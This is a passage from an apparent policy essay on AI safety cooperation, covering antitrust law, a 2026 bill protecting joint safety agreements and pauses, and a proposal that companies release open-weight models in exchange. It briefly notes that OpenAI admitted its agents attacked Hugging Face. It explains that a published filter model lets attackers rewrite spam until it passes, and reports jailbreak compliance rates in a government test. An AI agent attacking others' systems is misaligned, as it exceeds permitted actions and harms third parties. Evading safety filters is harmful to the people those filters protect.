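Publishing this kind of model is less risky than publishing a powerful general one, but it helps some attackers. A spammer who downloads a site's filter can rewrite a message privately until the filter lets it through. Shevlane and Dafoe raised a similar concern about programs that detect AI-made fakes. The download figures don't show how well the model works, and ROOST itself says it is not a perfect solution for every setting.

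### Whether competitors need legal permission to cooperate

Closed developers that want to cooperate on safety face a concern about American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Publishing weights or tests does not usually raise this concern. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

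Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust investigations may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when this would clearly do good. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, a modest remedy that would not need a new law.

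On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would go further, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information or help each other with serious AI security risks, including weapons, theft of models and loss of human control. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the development or release of a model, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

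A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the risks overall. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets under cover of sharing information, but that clause doesn't include agreements to delay models. The safeguards for those agreements are the notice and the need to prove the purpose.

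The notices would stay secret from the public. Some secrecy makes sense, because a notice might describe a dangerous ability or an unfixed flaw. But a law meant to help companies share safety information could leave the public knowing less about their decisions. For example, three companies could agree to hold back a model or not to publish weights, without outsiders ever learning why.

Senator Adam Schiff's office listed 14 organisations that supported the bill, including Google and several AI safety groups. Gold reported in September 2026 that senators had also pursued a narrow antitrust exemption through that year's defence legislation (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

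The companies don't agree on whether they need an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Dario Amodei has called for a narrow one and that some smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest ones. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes him as saying that an exemption "sure sounds like moat digging", meaning it would protect the companies from challengers.

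The 2025 joint tests support Lehane's position, at least for research. Two direct competitors tested each other's products and published the results without an exemption. Sharing tests and incident reports doesn't require them to sell less, charge more or delay a product.

An agreed slowdown is different because it would keep products off the market. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption to cover such an agreement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked lawyers in November whether existing law could already distinguish a genuine safety agreement of this kind from a harmful one. If it can't, companies have a better case for special protection for joint pauses than for joint research. Ferguson's suspicion is also more reasonable for pauses, since the leading companies could benefit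 commercially from pausing together.

### Open releases as the price of protection

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that companies using the antitrust protection should have to release capable open-weight versions of their models in return, on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk assessment.

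The institute's main concern is competition with China. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 percent. It also worries about security. In a 2025 US government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, while American comparison models complied with 8 percent. The institute notes that open-weight models need not have this defect, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was at least as hard to hijack as every DeepSeek model in the study.

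A regular supply of American weights would also help safety researchers, who could plan long projects and study models trained in much the same way as the closed products people use. But the proposal ties sharing warnings to releasing models, and neither depends on the other. A company might have an urgent warning to share with its rivals but no model that is both safe enough to release and good enough to compete with Chinese ones. The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow. If the condition put companies off using the protection, the protection would encourage less cooperation than intended.

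Researchers could gain a good deal even if companies released only their older models. The institute points out that the leading laboratories don't do this, partly because they fear distillation. Open models stronger than GPT-4o are already available, so publishing GPT-4o's weights now would probably add little risk, although OpenAI would still need to test what people could do with them. Outsiders could then repeat OpenAI's toxic persona study on the same model and rerun Anthropic's 2025 tests while observing the model's internal activity.
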